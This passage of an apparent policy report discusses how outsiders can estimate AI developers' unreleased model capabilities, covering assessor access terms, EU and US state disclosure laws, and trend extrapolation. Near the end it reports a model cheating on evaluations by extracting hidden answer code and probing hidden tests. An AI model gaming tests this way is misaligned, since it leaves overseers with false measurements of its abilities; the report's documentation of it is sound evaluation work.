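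The pilot's clear advantage over the other two is that it covered four companies in the same month, so one assessor could compare their internal models using similar methods. Nobody has published an equivalent of the November assessment for OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so applying Anthropic's ratio of 1.9 to either would be a guess.

### Terms to ask for

An assessor negotiating access should start with the right to publish its conclusions without a veto. METR had this right in November. It was also allowed to tell readers where redactions mattered; otherwise, they might have mistaken the AECI analysis for the whole case.

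Redactions should also have an end date. A competitor could use a current estimate of Anthropic's algorithmic progress, but would gain much less from the same estimate a year later. Anthropic could agree to release each redacted item after, say, twelve months, unless it gives the assessor a specific reason to keep it secret longer.

Forecasts offer the best opportunity for a compromise between confidentiality and publication. METR saw Anthropic's predictions of a future model's metrics but could not publish them. An assessor could keep a dated copy of such predictions and publish it alongside the actual results once the model is out. By then the developer would be giving away little, and outsiders would learn how accurate its forecasts are, because they would also see the wrong ones, which companies seldom announce. A few of these comparisons would show how much weight to give the developer's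 next private forecast.

For the trend, the assessor needs the score of every major model, including those the company never released, and the date most staff got access to each one. The list of models should come from the company's records of internal use, so that nobody can leave out a disappointing model. It is also worth asking for the figures behind any public statement that a measure is below a threshold.

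The assessor should write down the planned checks before starting and keep the right to report any that the company later drops, which is how the public knows about the missing check on Anthropic's compute. METR has admitted that the practices it used in a 2025 review would not withstand a developer trying to game them. Rerunning some benchmarks on the unreleased models and comparing the company's compute records with its bills would help. The assessor would need the pilot's hands-on access as well as the historical data to do this.

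Companies also have fair demands, above all that their secrets be kept. METR's *Updates* mention two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An assessor that holds a developer's forecasts will attract more serious attackers, so it may have to work on the company's premises or computers. METR also raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, and having its own money makes it easier to refuse bad terms.

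A developer that invites an assessor can still refuse any of these conditions or decline to invite an assessor again. Mowshowitz would like Congress to read METR's full report and supports journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena Anthropic for what it knows.

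## Using legal duties to report plans and forecasts

A developer can refuse to share information with METR, but not with a regulator that has a legal right to it. The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify regulators of some models before training starts, and laws in California and New York require summaries of the risks from models their staff already use. Developers give nearly all of this information to officials in confidence.

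### Notice of a planned model in the EU

A general-purpose model falls under the AI Act's strictest rules if it has "high impact capabilities" or the European Commission decides that it has equivalent ones (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 51*). The Act presumes such capabilities once training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will (European Commission's *Article 52*). The Act requires early notice because developers plan training carefully and allocate the compute in advance (Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*). The Commission's July 2025 guidelines tell developers to estimate the compute before a large pretraining run begins.

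The notice must show that the model meets the condition, normally with an estimate of training compute. The Act doesn't require the expected scores or the release date. Leading models passed 10^25 FLOP years ago, so a notice alone hardly narrows a forecast, but its date and compute estimate are more useful. An official who has them doesn't need to guess the number of chips the way Nesov did for Claude Opus 4.

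The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Act sets no deadline for adding a planned model, so outsiders can't rely on the list for early warning.

Developers may not have to give notice of some important models. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in SpringLex's *Article 52 Procedure*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A developer could argue that this covers a model meant only for its own staff. The guidelines also treat later versions built on the same pretraining run as the same model. OpenAI said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on an existing base. On this reading, it would not have to send a new notice for each version, however much RL it added.

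The duty to notify has applied since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Timeline estimates in the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes closest to a duty to forecast. Signing is voluntary but gives a company a simpler way to show that it complies with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

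Under that chapter, a developer divides each major risk, such as cyberattacks, into tiers. It then estimates when it will have a model above the highest tier its existing models have reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and has to explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

For example, a developer whose best model is at tier 2 for cyberattacks might report in March a 20% chance of reaching tier 3 by the end of September and a 60% chance by the end of the year. An official could score both forecasts in January, just as they would score an executive's dated milestone. Because each company defines its own tiers, the official couldn't directly compare dates across companies.

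The estimates are part of the company's safety framework, which the EU's AI Office receives unredacted. The public gets a summary at most, and the company may remove sensitive commercial information from it. The estimates can also go out of date, since the Code requires a review of the framework only about once a year. Anthropic's stated position on its own acceleration threshold changed within 15 days in autumn 2026.

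### Summaries of internal risk in California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting fine-tuning and RL. A company with such a model and more than $500 million in annual revenue must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses.

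A catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes committed without human supervision, or a model escaping control. The state could learn from a summary that a company has a powerful unreleased model, but the law does not require benchmark scores, the date staff got access, or any forecast. A company that rarely assesses its internal models has little to summarise, although it must publish a framework describing how it assesses them.

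The summaries are exempt from the public records law, and only state officials with a specific need to know may read them. Legislators considered making the internal risk assessments public but later amended the bill to keep the summaries confidential, according to a California Assembly analysis. The state's annual reports, which begin in January 2027, will give anonymised, aggregated information about safety incidents and whistleblowers' reports, but the law doesn't require them to cover the summaries.

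SB 53 still gives outsiders some information. A large developer has to publish its framework, and announce and justify any material change within 30 days. An assessor can compare versions, as with securities filings, to find changed thresholds. A company may rewrite a threshold when it expects to cross it. If the company redacts a published document, it has to describe what it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which makes the company's public claims a little more trustworthy, but the maximum penalty is only $1 million.

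New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, mostly follows California's law, with three useful differences. A company needs the state's agreement to submit its internal-risk summaries on a schedule other than quarterly. Officials may pass these summaries to other government bodies, whereas California's law provides for this only with incident and whistleblower reports. The state office may also add reporting requirements, so it could try to ask for training plans without a new law.

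The office is just starting work. It made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). By November it had opened registration for large developers, and the state's attorney general had announced an enforcement unit (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). The registration form covers the company's owners and contacts, not its models.

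Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026, and most of it also takes effect on 1 January. It requires confidential risk assessments every three months or on an agreed schedule (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that it is the first state AI law to make developers hire independent auditors.

These legal duties could change. In December 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national standard (Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues, 2026, *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*).

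The compute threshold is a more immediate problem because, by Kaplan's account, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used too little compute to meet the definition in either California or New York. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the state's definition, taking into account how easily outsiders could verify which models qualify. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects how California carries out the law to matter across the United States and abroad.

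### The former US rule on planned training

For about 15 months, the US government had a broader right to know about training plans than any American authority has now. On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to have the Commerce Department collect reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, the most powerful models. The companies had to report ongoing and planned training, how they protected it from theft, who held the finished models, and how the models performed in safety tests.

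The order set a provisional threshold of 10^26 operations. It also covered anyone who owned a computing cluster in a single data centre with a peak speed of at least 10^20 operations a second. The developer with 100,000 chips in the earlier hardware example would have exactly met that speed threshold.

In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly and having each cover activities planned for the next six months. The department would then have learned about a typical large training run before it began. But the proposed rule would not have required companies to report how capable they expected their models to be, and the reports would have been confidential.

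Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, before the department had finished the rule.

### One training run from planning to internal use

Suppose a large developer operates in California and New York and sells its models in Europe. On 1 March 2027, its managers approve a pretraining run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, to start on 1 May and last 90 days. Reinforcement learning follows, and staff get access to the model on 15 September. The company hasn't decided whether to release it.

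| Stage | What an authority learns | What no authority learns |
|---|---|---|
| Planning, 1 March | EU, by 15 March: the model will pass 10^25 FLOP, with an estimate of compute | results of small runs, expected loss, planned dates |
| Pretraining, 1 May to 30 July | nothing new | the loss curve, delays, whether the model is better than expected |
| RL, August to mid-September | nothing new | internal scores, the gain from RL |
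| Internal use, from 15 September | California and New York, in a later summary: any risks the company has assessed | how much the model speeds up research, plans for its successor |

The right-hand column lists what the company could keep private without breaking these laws. If the company has signed the Code, the AI Office will also have the company's latest estimate of when a model will reach a new risk tier.

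The summaries can arrive late. If the company sends one on 30 September but doesn't finish assessing the new model until October, the states will first read about it on 31 December, 107 days after staff got access, and the public may still know nothing about it.

Suppose the run uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP instead. The state laws don't apply at first. They start to apply if the company uses another 3 × 10^25 FLOP on RL, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26, but not if it uses only 10^25. If the company plans to keep the model for its own researchers, it may argue that it doesn't have to notify the EU either. Kaplan's disclosure shows that a model of this size could be among the best in the world, and the company could train it without any of these authorities hearing of it.

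### Proposals for wider disclosure

In a 2025 submission on the US government's AI Action Plan, METR recommended mandatory reporting of training runs above a certain size, and measuring how far leading developers had automated their research. In June that year, METR published a post on what companies should share about the risks of their most advanced models. According to PulseAugur's machine-written summary, *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, the post called for more information about training and internal capabilities, including those of unreleased models. Companies could give the most sensitive information only to governments, outside researchers or a trusted intermediary.

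The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about dangers of superintelligence, also wants disclosure to start early. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, MIRI welcomes a Senate bill to test advanced AI but regrets that the bill requires no disclosure before training or internal use. MIRI argues that without such a duty, a government can't be confident it knows what companies have built until they release it.

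New York legislators proposed a stronger RAISE Act in late October 2026. According to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), developers would report every quarter on how much of their AI research is automated and whether models are speeding up work on their successors. They would have 72 hours to report a significant increase in a model's risk or in automated research capabilities. The bill would cover companies that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years, even if they have released nothing. State-licensed examiners would check the companies' claims. If the bill had been in force in summer 2026, New York might have learned of the acceleration at Anthropic months before METR's assessment.

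The same month, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation made a similar proposal to federal officials that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in Congress that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before release. Officials would learn a lot about finished models from evaluations, but little about the next ones unless the regulator also collected developers' plans. None of the bills would override stronger state laws, a change from July, when the sponsors of the original FRONTIER Act said they wanted uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of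 state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

Piper's proposal needs no new law. A congressional committee can subpoena documents and testimony if they bear on possible legislation, and trade secrecy alone doesn't entitle a company to refuse. A subpoena could cover the forecasts that METR saw at Anthropic but couldn't publish. The committee could then decide how much to make public. However, a company can negotiate or fight in court for months, and even a successful subpoena provides figures from only one point in time. An assessor needs the same figures every quarter to tell whether progress is speeding up.

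Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, list 14 measures that such reports could include. They suggest four for confidential reporting to governments:

- how often companies use AI for high-stakes decisions
- incidents in which AI subverts human control
- how companies divide their compute
- the share of R&D spending that goes to capital, such as chips, instead of staff

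A rising capital share could mean that AI is taking over researchers' work, but it would also rise if a company just bought more chips, so Chan and colleagues recommend reading several measures together. All four measures describe the present, so a forecaster would still have to extrapolate from them.

To protect individual companies, governments could publish industry-wide aggregates of the measures. Suppose that AI-run research takes up 12%, 20% and 40% of R&D compute at three developers. The published average would be 24%, and an assessor could not tell that one company had reached 40%. The company at 12% could still work out that its two rivals averaged 30%. Publishing the highest figure without naming the company would be more useful for locating the internal frontier.

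The LessWrong post *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* goes much further, proposing that developers let others, including competitors, use their internal models. A company would then gain less from racing ahead in secret. The post argues that because the rule would work through incentives, regulators wouldn't have to keep redefining which capabilities are dangerous. It also notes that a company could defeat the rule by charging rivals absurdly high prices.

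### Objections and replies

**Reports could expose trade secrets and help rivals.** A rival that knew a developer's schedule could hurry to release its own model first, and one that saw the small-run results could learn which methods to copy. METR itself acknowledged the danger of leaking competitive information. Giving reports only to officials reduces the risk, but officials can expose secrets by accident, as the xAI leak showed, and a collection of every developer's plans would be an attractive target for spies.

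Some plans are more sensitive than others. A training run's start date and total compute reveal little about how the developer trains its models, though a detailed scaling curve might reveal a lot. Anthropic has already published its loss curve and the size of its computing contracts. A law could require developers to report the less sensitive facts first and delay publication by a year. By then, the facts would be of little use to a rival but could still be used to check past forecasts.

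Reported plans can become outdated within weeks. A report on Anthropic's plans in early November 2026 might have given a start date for its next pretraining run that was wrong by the end of the month. A similar report on OpenAI's plans would have included the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company shelved a few weeks later. Officials might treat such plans as promises, and companies might respond with forecasts too vague to be wrong.

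Requiring developers to give dated ranges and update them after any large change would deal with much of this. The updates would also show how often a developer's schedule slips and by how much. The law would have to protect developers who make honest mistakes. SB 53 already exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time, and legislators could apply the same test to forecasts.

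If a company has to report every worrying result, it may run fewer tests. METR concedes this, and California's duty to summarise "any assessment" could have the same effect. Requiring companies to report fixed measures would reduce this problem, since a company can't easily avoid knowing, for example, how much compute it used. Independent auditors could also check whether the company skipped obvious tests.

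SB 53's reports offer the public little benefit. Buck and Anders, who estimated that employees are about 2.5 months ahead, class them as a weak form of transparency. They expect the leading company to become more secretive just as information becomes more valuable, so the public may get a say only after irreversible decisions have been made. A confidential report helps outside assessors only if officials can share some of its contents.

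Officials could publish a broad judgement, for instance that at least one developer's internal models are more than three months ahead of the public frontier. New York's annual reports may include anything the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, but the first isn't due until 2028. In the meantime, *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states exchange the confidential reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

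AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) recommends starting with compulsory transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Reporting duties can also become outdated, as the 10^26 compute threshold shows. One remedy is to base the duty on AI development spending, as New York's new bill does. A company that trains a leading model with less compute would still have to report, and officials could check its spending against its accounts.

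## Extrapolating the public trend and correcting its lag

Most assessors will never read a confidential report to a regulator, but they can fit a line to dated public scores and extend it. How far that line falls short of a developer's best internal models depends on how long the developer keeps its models in house and on whether the pace of progress has changed recently.

### The size of the lag

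If a developer's best internal model gains a constant *s* points a year, and the public frontier reaches each score *d* months after the internal one, the public frontier is always *s* × *d*/12 points behind. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a line to eight of its models, ending with Opus 4.6, and got a slope of about 13.6 AECI points a year. With a gap of three months, the shortfall is 13.6 × 0.25, or 3.4 points. An assessor who knows the gap can add 3.4 points to the public line. Because the line has the right slope, the same correction works for next year's forecast.

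Now suppose that progress speeds up from *s* to *s′*. For the next *d* months, public scores stay on the old line, because the developer is still releasing models that its staff had before the change. Then public scores start to rise faster, but they are noisy, and outsiders need *m* more months of data before they believe it. By that time the internal frontier has risen by *s′*(*d* + *m*) since the change, while the old public line has got only *s* × *m* above the level where the internal frontier started. The difference is:

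shortfall = s′(d + m) − s·m = s·d + (s′ − s)(d + m)

This example uses *s* = 13.6, a gap of three months, six months to notice, and *s′* = 1.9*s*, where 1.9 is the ratio METR found in Anthropic's scores.

| Part of the shortfall | AECI points | Months of progress at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Release gap at the old pace | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Extra progress during the release gap | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| Extra progress while outsiders are unconvinced | 6.1 | 5.4 |
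| Total | 12.6 | 11.1 |

An assessor who knows the release gap can remove only the first 3.4 points of error. Starting from the newest public score instead of the fitted line removes another 6.1, because that score already includes six months of faster progress. The two corrections leave an error of about three points in the estimate of today's internal frontier.

Correcting the lag doesn't fix the slope. If the assessor keeps using the old slope, the forecast falls another 12.2 points behind over the following year. Without either correction, it would be about 25 points too low by then.

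### How long outsiders take to notice

The six months in the example are roughly what we would expect from the noise in the scores. In Epoch AI's data from late 2025, GPT-5.2 had an ECI of 152, with an interval from 149 to 157. After the speed-up in the example, public scores move away from the old line by about one point a month, so the gap takes three to five months to exceed an error of that size. Even then, one high score could be a fluke or a one-time jump.

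Claude Mythos Preview was such a case. In April 2026 it scored 5.8 points above Anthropic's trend line, which put it about five months ahead of the trend. Nine days later Anthropic announced Opus 4.7, which scored only one point above the line, within the margin of error. Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos Preview, so it didn't show that the frontier had slowed again, but it gave anyone who doubted the acceleration a reason to wait for more evidence.

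Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considered four explanations for Mythos Preview's score:

- It was a fluke, or Anthropic was catching up after a slow period.
- Anthropic had increased its training compute by an unusual amount, which it couldn't keep doing.
- The model had learned general skills for long tasks, so progress on such tasks would keep speeding up.
- AI had made Anthropic's researchers much more productive.

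Todd thought the first two most plausible and wanted to see whether the next one or two major models were also above the trend. Outsiders who converted Anthropic's figure to Epoch's scale found Mythos Preview roughly on the industry's trend, which was another reason for doubt. This caution was sensible, but it took time. METR published its estimate of 1.9 in November, seven months after Mythos Preview and thirteen months after the date it used for the change of pace. If *d* + *m* is thirteen months instead of nine, the shortfall in the example rises from 12.6 points to 16.7.

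Outsiders might have done better with the public index. nostalgebraist points out that Anthropic's change of pace is visible in ECI scores without including any internal models. On Epoch's scale, Anthropic's best public score rose from 130 in June 2024 to 149.9 in November 2025, or 13.9 points a year. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 implies about 25 points a year since then, 1.8 times the earlier rate. This is close to METR's figure, though the calculation uses only three models and old scores can shift a little when Epoch AI refits its index.

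Across the industry, the best public score rose by about 16.6 points a year between April 2024 and November 2025 and by about 20 in the following year, only 1.2 times as fast. This fits nostalgebraist's account, in which OpenAI and Anthropic each roughly doubled their pace once, at different times. Those two doublings don't mean the industry is moving four times as fast. But if Anthropic stays in the lead and keeps gaining 25 points a year, the best public score will rise by 25 points a year instead of 20 without any company speeding up further.

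The 2024 acceleration took even longer to establish. Epoch AI dates it to April 2024 and estimates that the best ECI score grew about 90% faster afterwards. It published this finding about twenty months later, partly because it had not built the index yet. GPT-4 Turbo had the best score in April 2024, at 127. An assessor who extended the slower pace from there would have predicted about 141 for November 2025, but Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 that month.

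### Choosing a curve

In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight curves on four measures of capability. It refitted each curve after every new score and judged it mainly by its errors over the following six months. Using one straight line for reasoning models and another for the rest worked best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But several curves that steepen continuously did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine the growth rate precisely. An assessor can reasonably extend a straight line for six months, but past data won't settle whether the line should bend upwards after that.

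The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each task and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suspects that developers have not used RL to train models for such conditions. The data also cover only about a year before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. The three measures that did speed up consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. An assessor who forecasts other kinds of work should use a smaller acceleration or a wider range.

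Even within these subjects, which model leads depends on the tests. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports an overall ECI of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, but on software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. The software score is probably the better one to follow for estimating how soon AI will speed up AI research.

Time horizons give an assessor a second trend to extend, but estimates of how fast they double have changed a lot. METR's first estimate, in March 2025, was seven months. In August, the LessWrong post *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR (2026) revised its series in January using a larger set of tasks and recalculated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models. The revised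 horizons had doubled about every four months since 2024, and about every three months among models from 2025.

The table applies each doubling time to Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of five hours.

| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Five hours becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 16 hours |
| 135 days | 6.5-fold | 33 hours |
| 4 months | 8-fold | 40 hours |
| 3 months | 16-fold | 80 hours |

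The highest forecast is almost five times the lowest, though all four doubling times come from the same series. The longest period gives the slowest growth because most of its data come from before the acceleration. The shortest period has the fewest models, so one unusual release can change its estimate greatly.

The doubling time is still more reliable than the horizons themselves. METR treats the time a person needs for each task as exactly known, although it often comes from a few attempts or a guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for this uncertainty, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time could also change if METR gave the harder tasks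 to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not check. It is therefore safer to forecast that horizons will grow eightfold than that they will reach 40 hours.

Equal multiples of the time horizon may not be equal improvements, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks, using a flexible curve to relate how long a task takes people to how hard it is for AIs. Tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as hard for AIs as tasks that take 30 minutes, while difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A trend fitted to models whose horizons were passing through the two-to-30-minute range will overestimate later growth.

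Indexes have a similar problem. The essay *General capability* argues that benchmarks can show that one model is better than another but not how much better. If so, "1.9 times as fast" partly depends on how Epoch AI and Anthropic chose to space their scales. A lag in months doesn't depend on that spacing. If the public gets a model as good as today's internal one in three months, the lag is three months on any scale that ranks models correctly. An assessor should report the lag in months as well as in points.

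### Forecasts that were too high and too low

An assessor can't correct the lag simply by raising every forecast, because some extrapolations in 2025 were much too high. Greenblatt had seen fairly strong arguments for very fast progress that year, since developers were greatly expanding RL and several were finishing training runs much bigger than GPT-4's. Progress that fast might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August, but GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Horizons passed eight hours by February 2026, when Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, so the fast forecast was up to six months early.

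The scenario *AI 2027*, from April 2025, was also too optimistic about that year's scores. In the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), one commenter noted that the scenario's fastest-growing curve had AI completing four-hour tasks 80% of the time at the end of 2025. At that success rate, GPT-5 managed 25-minute tasks, and Todd puts Opus 4.6 at only about an hour. Another commenter compared the scenario with scores on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs. In the scenario, the score reached 85% by the end of August, but the best model was at about 75%.

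A steep line through one new model can be just as misleading. In April 2026, Anthropic placed the break at Opus 4.6 and got a slope of 67.4 points a year. Extending that slope to November would have given a gain of about 39 points, while the slope that dprkay reads from METR's later chart gives only 17.

In 2026 the forecasts were mostly too low. Cotra's median forecast of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year looked outdated within two months. METR had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Cotra then guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by December, and doubted that METR could make tasks long enough to check.

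Forecasters who had built a detailed model of AI research did no better. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated from METR's assessment that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. (METR attributes about 80% of a doubling to AI, and 2^0.8 is about 1.74.) Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the probability of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November below 4%. If the estimate is right, that forecast has a Brier score of at least 0.92, close to the worst possible score of 1.

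Lifland and colleagues also calculate that this speed-up was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The scenario therefore overestimated benchmark scores in 2025 but underestimated the acceleration of research in 2026.

The high forecasts assumed a speed-up that had not yet appeared in the scores, based on what developers were thought to be doing. The low ones mostly assumed that an earlier pace would continue after it had changed. These cases are too few to estimate an average error, and forecasters who publish their mistakes may not be typical. Still, the cases don't support adding a fixed amount for private information beyond the correction for the release gap. It is better to start from the newest score and make the range wider above the central slope than below it.

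### When the tests are too easy

A benchmark saturates when the best models get nearly everything right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that a bad model and a terrible one can both score 0%, which hides the difference between them. The same happens at 100%. On the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, Epoch AI's formula gives Fable 5.1 about 98.0% and Fable 5.2 about 99.8%. The two models are ten ECI points apart, but they would differ by only about two answers on a test of 100 questions. Models at 140 and 150 ECI points, which are also ten points apart, would differ by 47 answers.

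Combining many benchmarks helps only while some of them are still hard. METR's original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less. METR added longer ones in January 2026, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the larger set as nearly saturated. METR set its 16-hour limit in May, when it added an early version of Mythos Preview. Todd had estimated Mythos Preview's horizon at around 40 hours, but the longest task in the set took 30. Kinniment and colleagues were still reporting this problem in November.

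A forecaster who wants a leading model's time horizon may therefore have to start from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, a measurement that is ten months old. If horizons have kept doubling every four months, they have grown almost sixfold since then. Saturation also makes a change of pace harder to see, because models near the top of a test can improve a lot while their scores barely move. In the earlier example, each extra month outsiders take to notice the change adds another point to the shortfall.

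Cheating can also make a measurement unreliable. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and in another it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. METR found that the measured horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated these attempts. An assessor who adds such a model to a trend should show the result with and without the cheating runs.

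### The age of the evidence

An official assessment is further behind when people read it than when it was written. The first edition of the International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025 and covered evidence up to early December 2024. The second came out in February 2026 and covered evidence from before December 2025. Each was about two months out of date when it was published, and the first was almost 14 months out of date when the second replaced it.

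Two interim updates to the report came out in October and November 2025. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* explains why. By then, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help someone make biological or similar weapons. Without an update, readers would have waited until February to find this in the report. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4, one of those models, in May, so even the October update was about five months behind.

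The best public ECI score was 154 before the second edition's cut-off and 174 by November 2026. An estimate of the public frontier taken from that edition was therefore 20 points too low by then, even before allowing for internal models. METR's assessment of Anthropic, by comparison, came out a week after the work ended, but it covered only one company.

Readers can bring an old figure up to date:

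current internal frontier ≈ last score + recent pace × (age of the score + release gap)

On 24 February 2026, when Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview, Gemini 3 Pro's score of 154 was a little over three months old. Adding progress for those months and for a three-month release gap, at the recent pace of 16.6 points a year, gives about 163. Outsiders later estimated that Mythos Preview would score about 161 on Epoch's scale, and Todd had heard that this was slightly too high. Compared with that estimate, the corrected figure was about two points too high, while the uncorrected score was about seven points too low. One success doesn't prove much, but the method needed no private information.

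### An estimate for November 2027

The same method can produce a twelve-month forecast of Anthropic's best internal model. Fable 5.2's score of 174, from 9 November 2026, provides the starting point:

forecast = latest public score + old pace × acceleration × (1 year + release gap)

The old pace of 13.6 points a year comes from AECI, but Anthropic's public models gained almost the same amount on Epoch's scale before the change. The central value for the acceleration is 1.9, with METR's range of 1.3 to 3. The release gap is three months, with a range of one to six because developers held back several models in autumn 2026.

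174 + 13.6 × 1.9 × 1.25 ≈ 206

The table changes one input at a time. The range for the latest score reflects the width of Epoch AI's intervals for leading models in late 2025, and the higher figure for the old pace comes from another of Anthropic's fits.

| Input | Low value | Forecast | High value | Forecast | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | 1.3 | 196 | 3 | 225 | 29 |
| Release gap | 1 month | 202 | 6 months | 213 | 11 |
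| Latest public score | 170 | 202 | 178 | 210 | 8 |
| Old pace | 13.6 | 206 | 15.5 | 211 | 5 |

The acceleration is by far the largest source of error. If the four errors are independent, an assessor can combine them by squaring the distances from 206 on each side, adding the squares and taking the square root, which gives a range of about 195 to 227. Knowing the release gap exactly would narrow the range by only about two points, but knowing the acceleration exactly would narrow it to about 200 to 215. An assessor who can ask a developer only one question should therefore ask how fast its internal scores are rising, rather than when it will release the next model.

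Two simpler methods give estimates below the range. Adding a year at Anthropic's old pace to 174 gives 188, and adding a year at the industry's recent pace of 20 points gives 194. Multiplying the industry's earlier pace of 16.6 points a year by the ratio of 1.4 that METR found for all developers, and using the same release gap, gives 203. That is close to 206, but the two estimates are not fully independent because they share a starting score and a release gap.

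The formula assumes a constant pace all year. If the acceleration rose steadily from 1.9 to 3, the forecast would be 214. Lifland and colleagues show how much this assumption can matter in their forecast of when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AIs. Extending the recent pace in a straight line puts this in the second half of 2027. Their full model, in which AI speeds up its own development, gives a median of February 2027 once they restrict it to cases that match METR's estimate. Cotra likewise argues that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

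Progress could also slow. A complete six-week halt would reduce progress by about three points at the current pace, but Anthropic's delay to its next pretraining run should reduce it by less because smaller-scale research is continuing. If much of Anthropic's recent gain came from catching up on RL, as nostalgebraist suspects, its pace might stop rising but would not necessarily fall.

### Wording the estimate

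A reader should be able to tell which model the forecast is about, when the evidence ends and which assumption matters most. For this estimate, an assessor could write:

> Anthropic's best internal model will probably score between 195 and 227 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November 2027, with a central estimate of 206. Its best public model scored 174 in November 2026. The estimate uses evidence published by 5 December 2026 and assumes that Anthropic's models are improving 1.3 to 3 times as fast as before October 2025, and that the public frontier is one to six months behind the internal one. Most of the uncertainty is about the pace of improvement.

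The assessor also has to put a number on "probably", because METR gave no probability for its range of 1.3 to 3. About 80% seems reasonable for the final range, given how often recent forecasts have missed.

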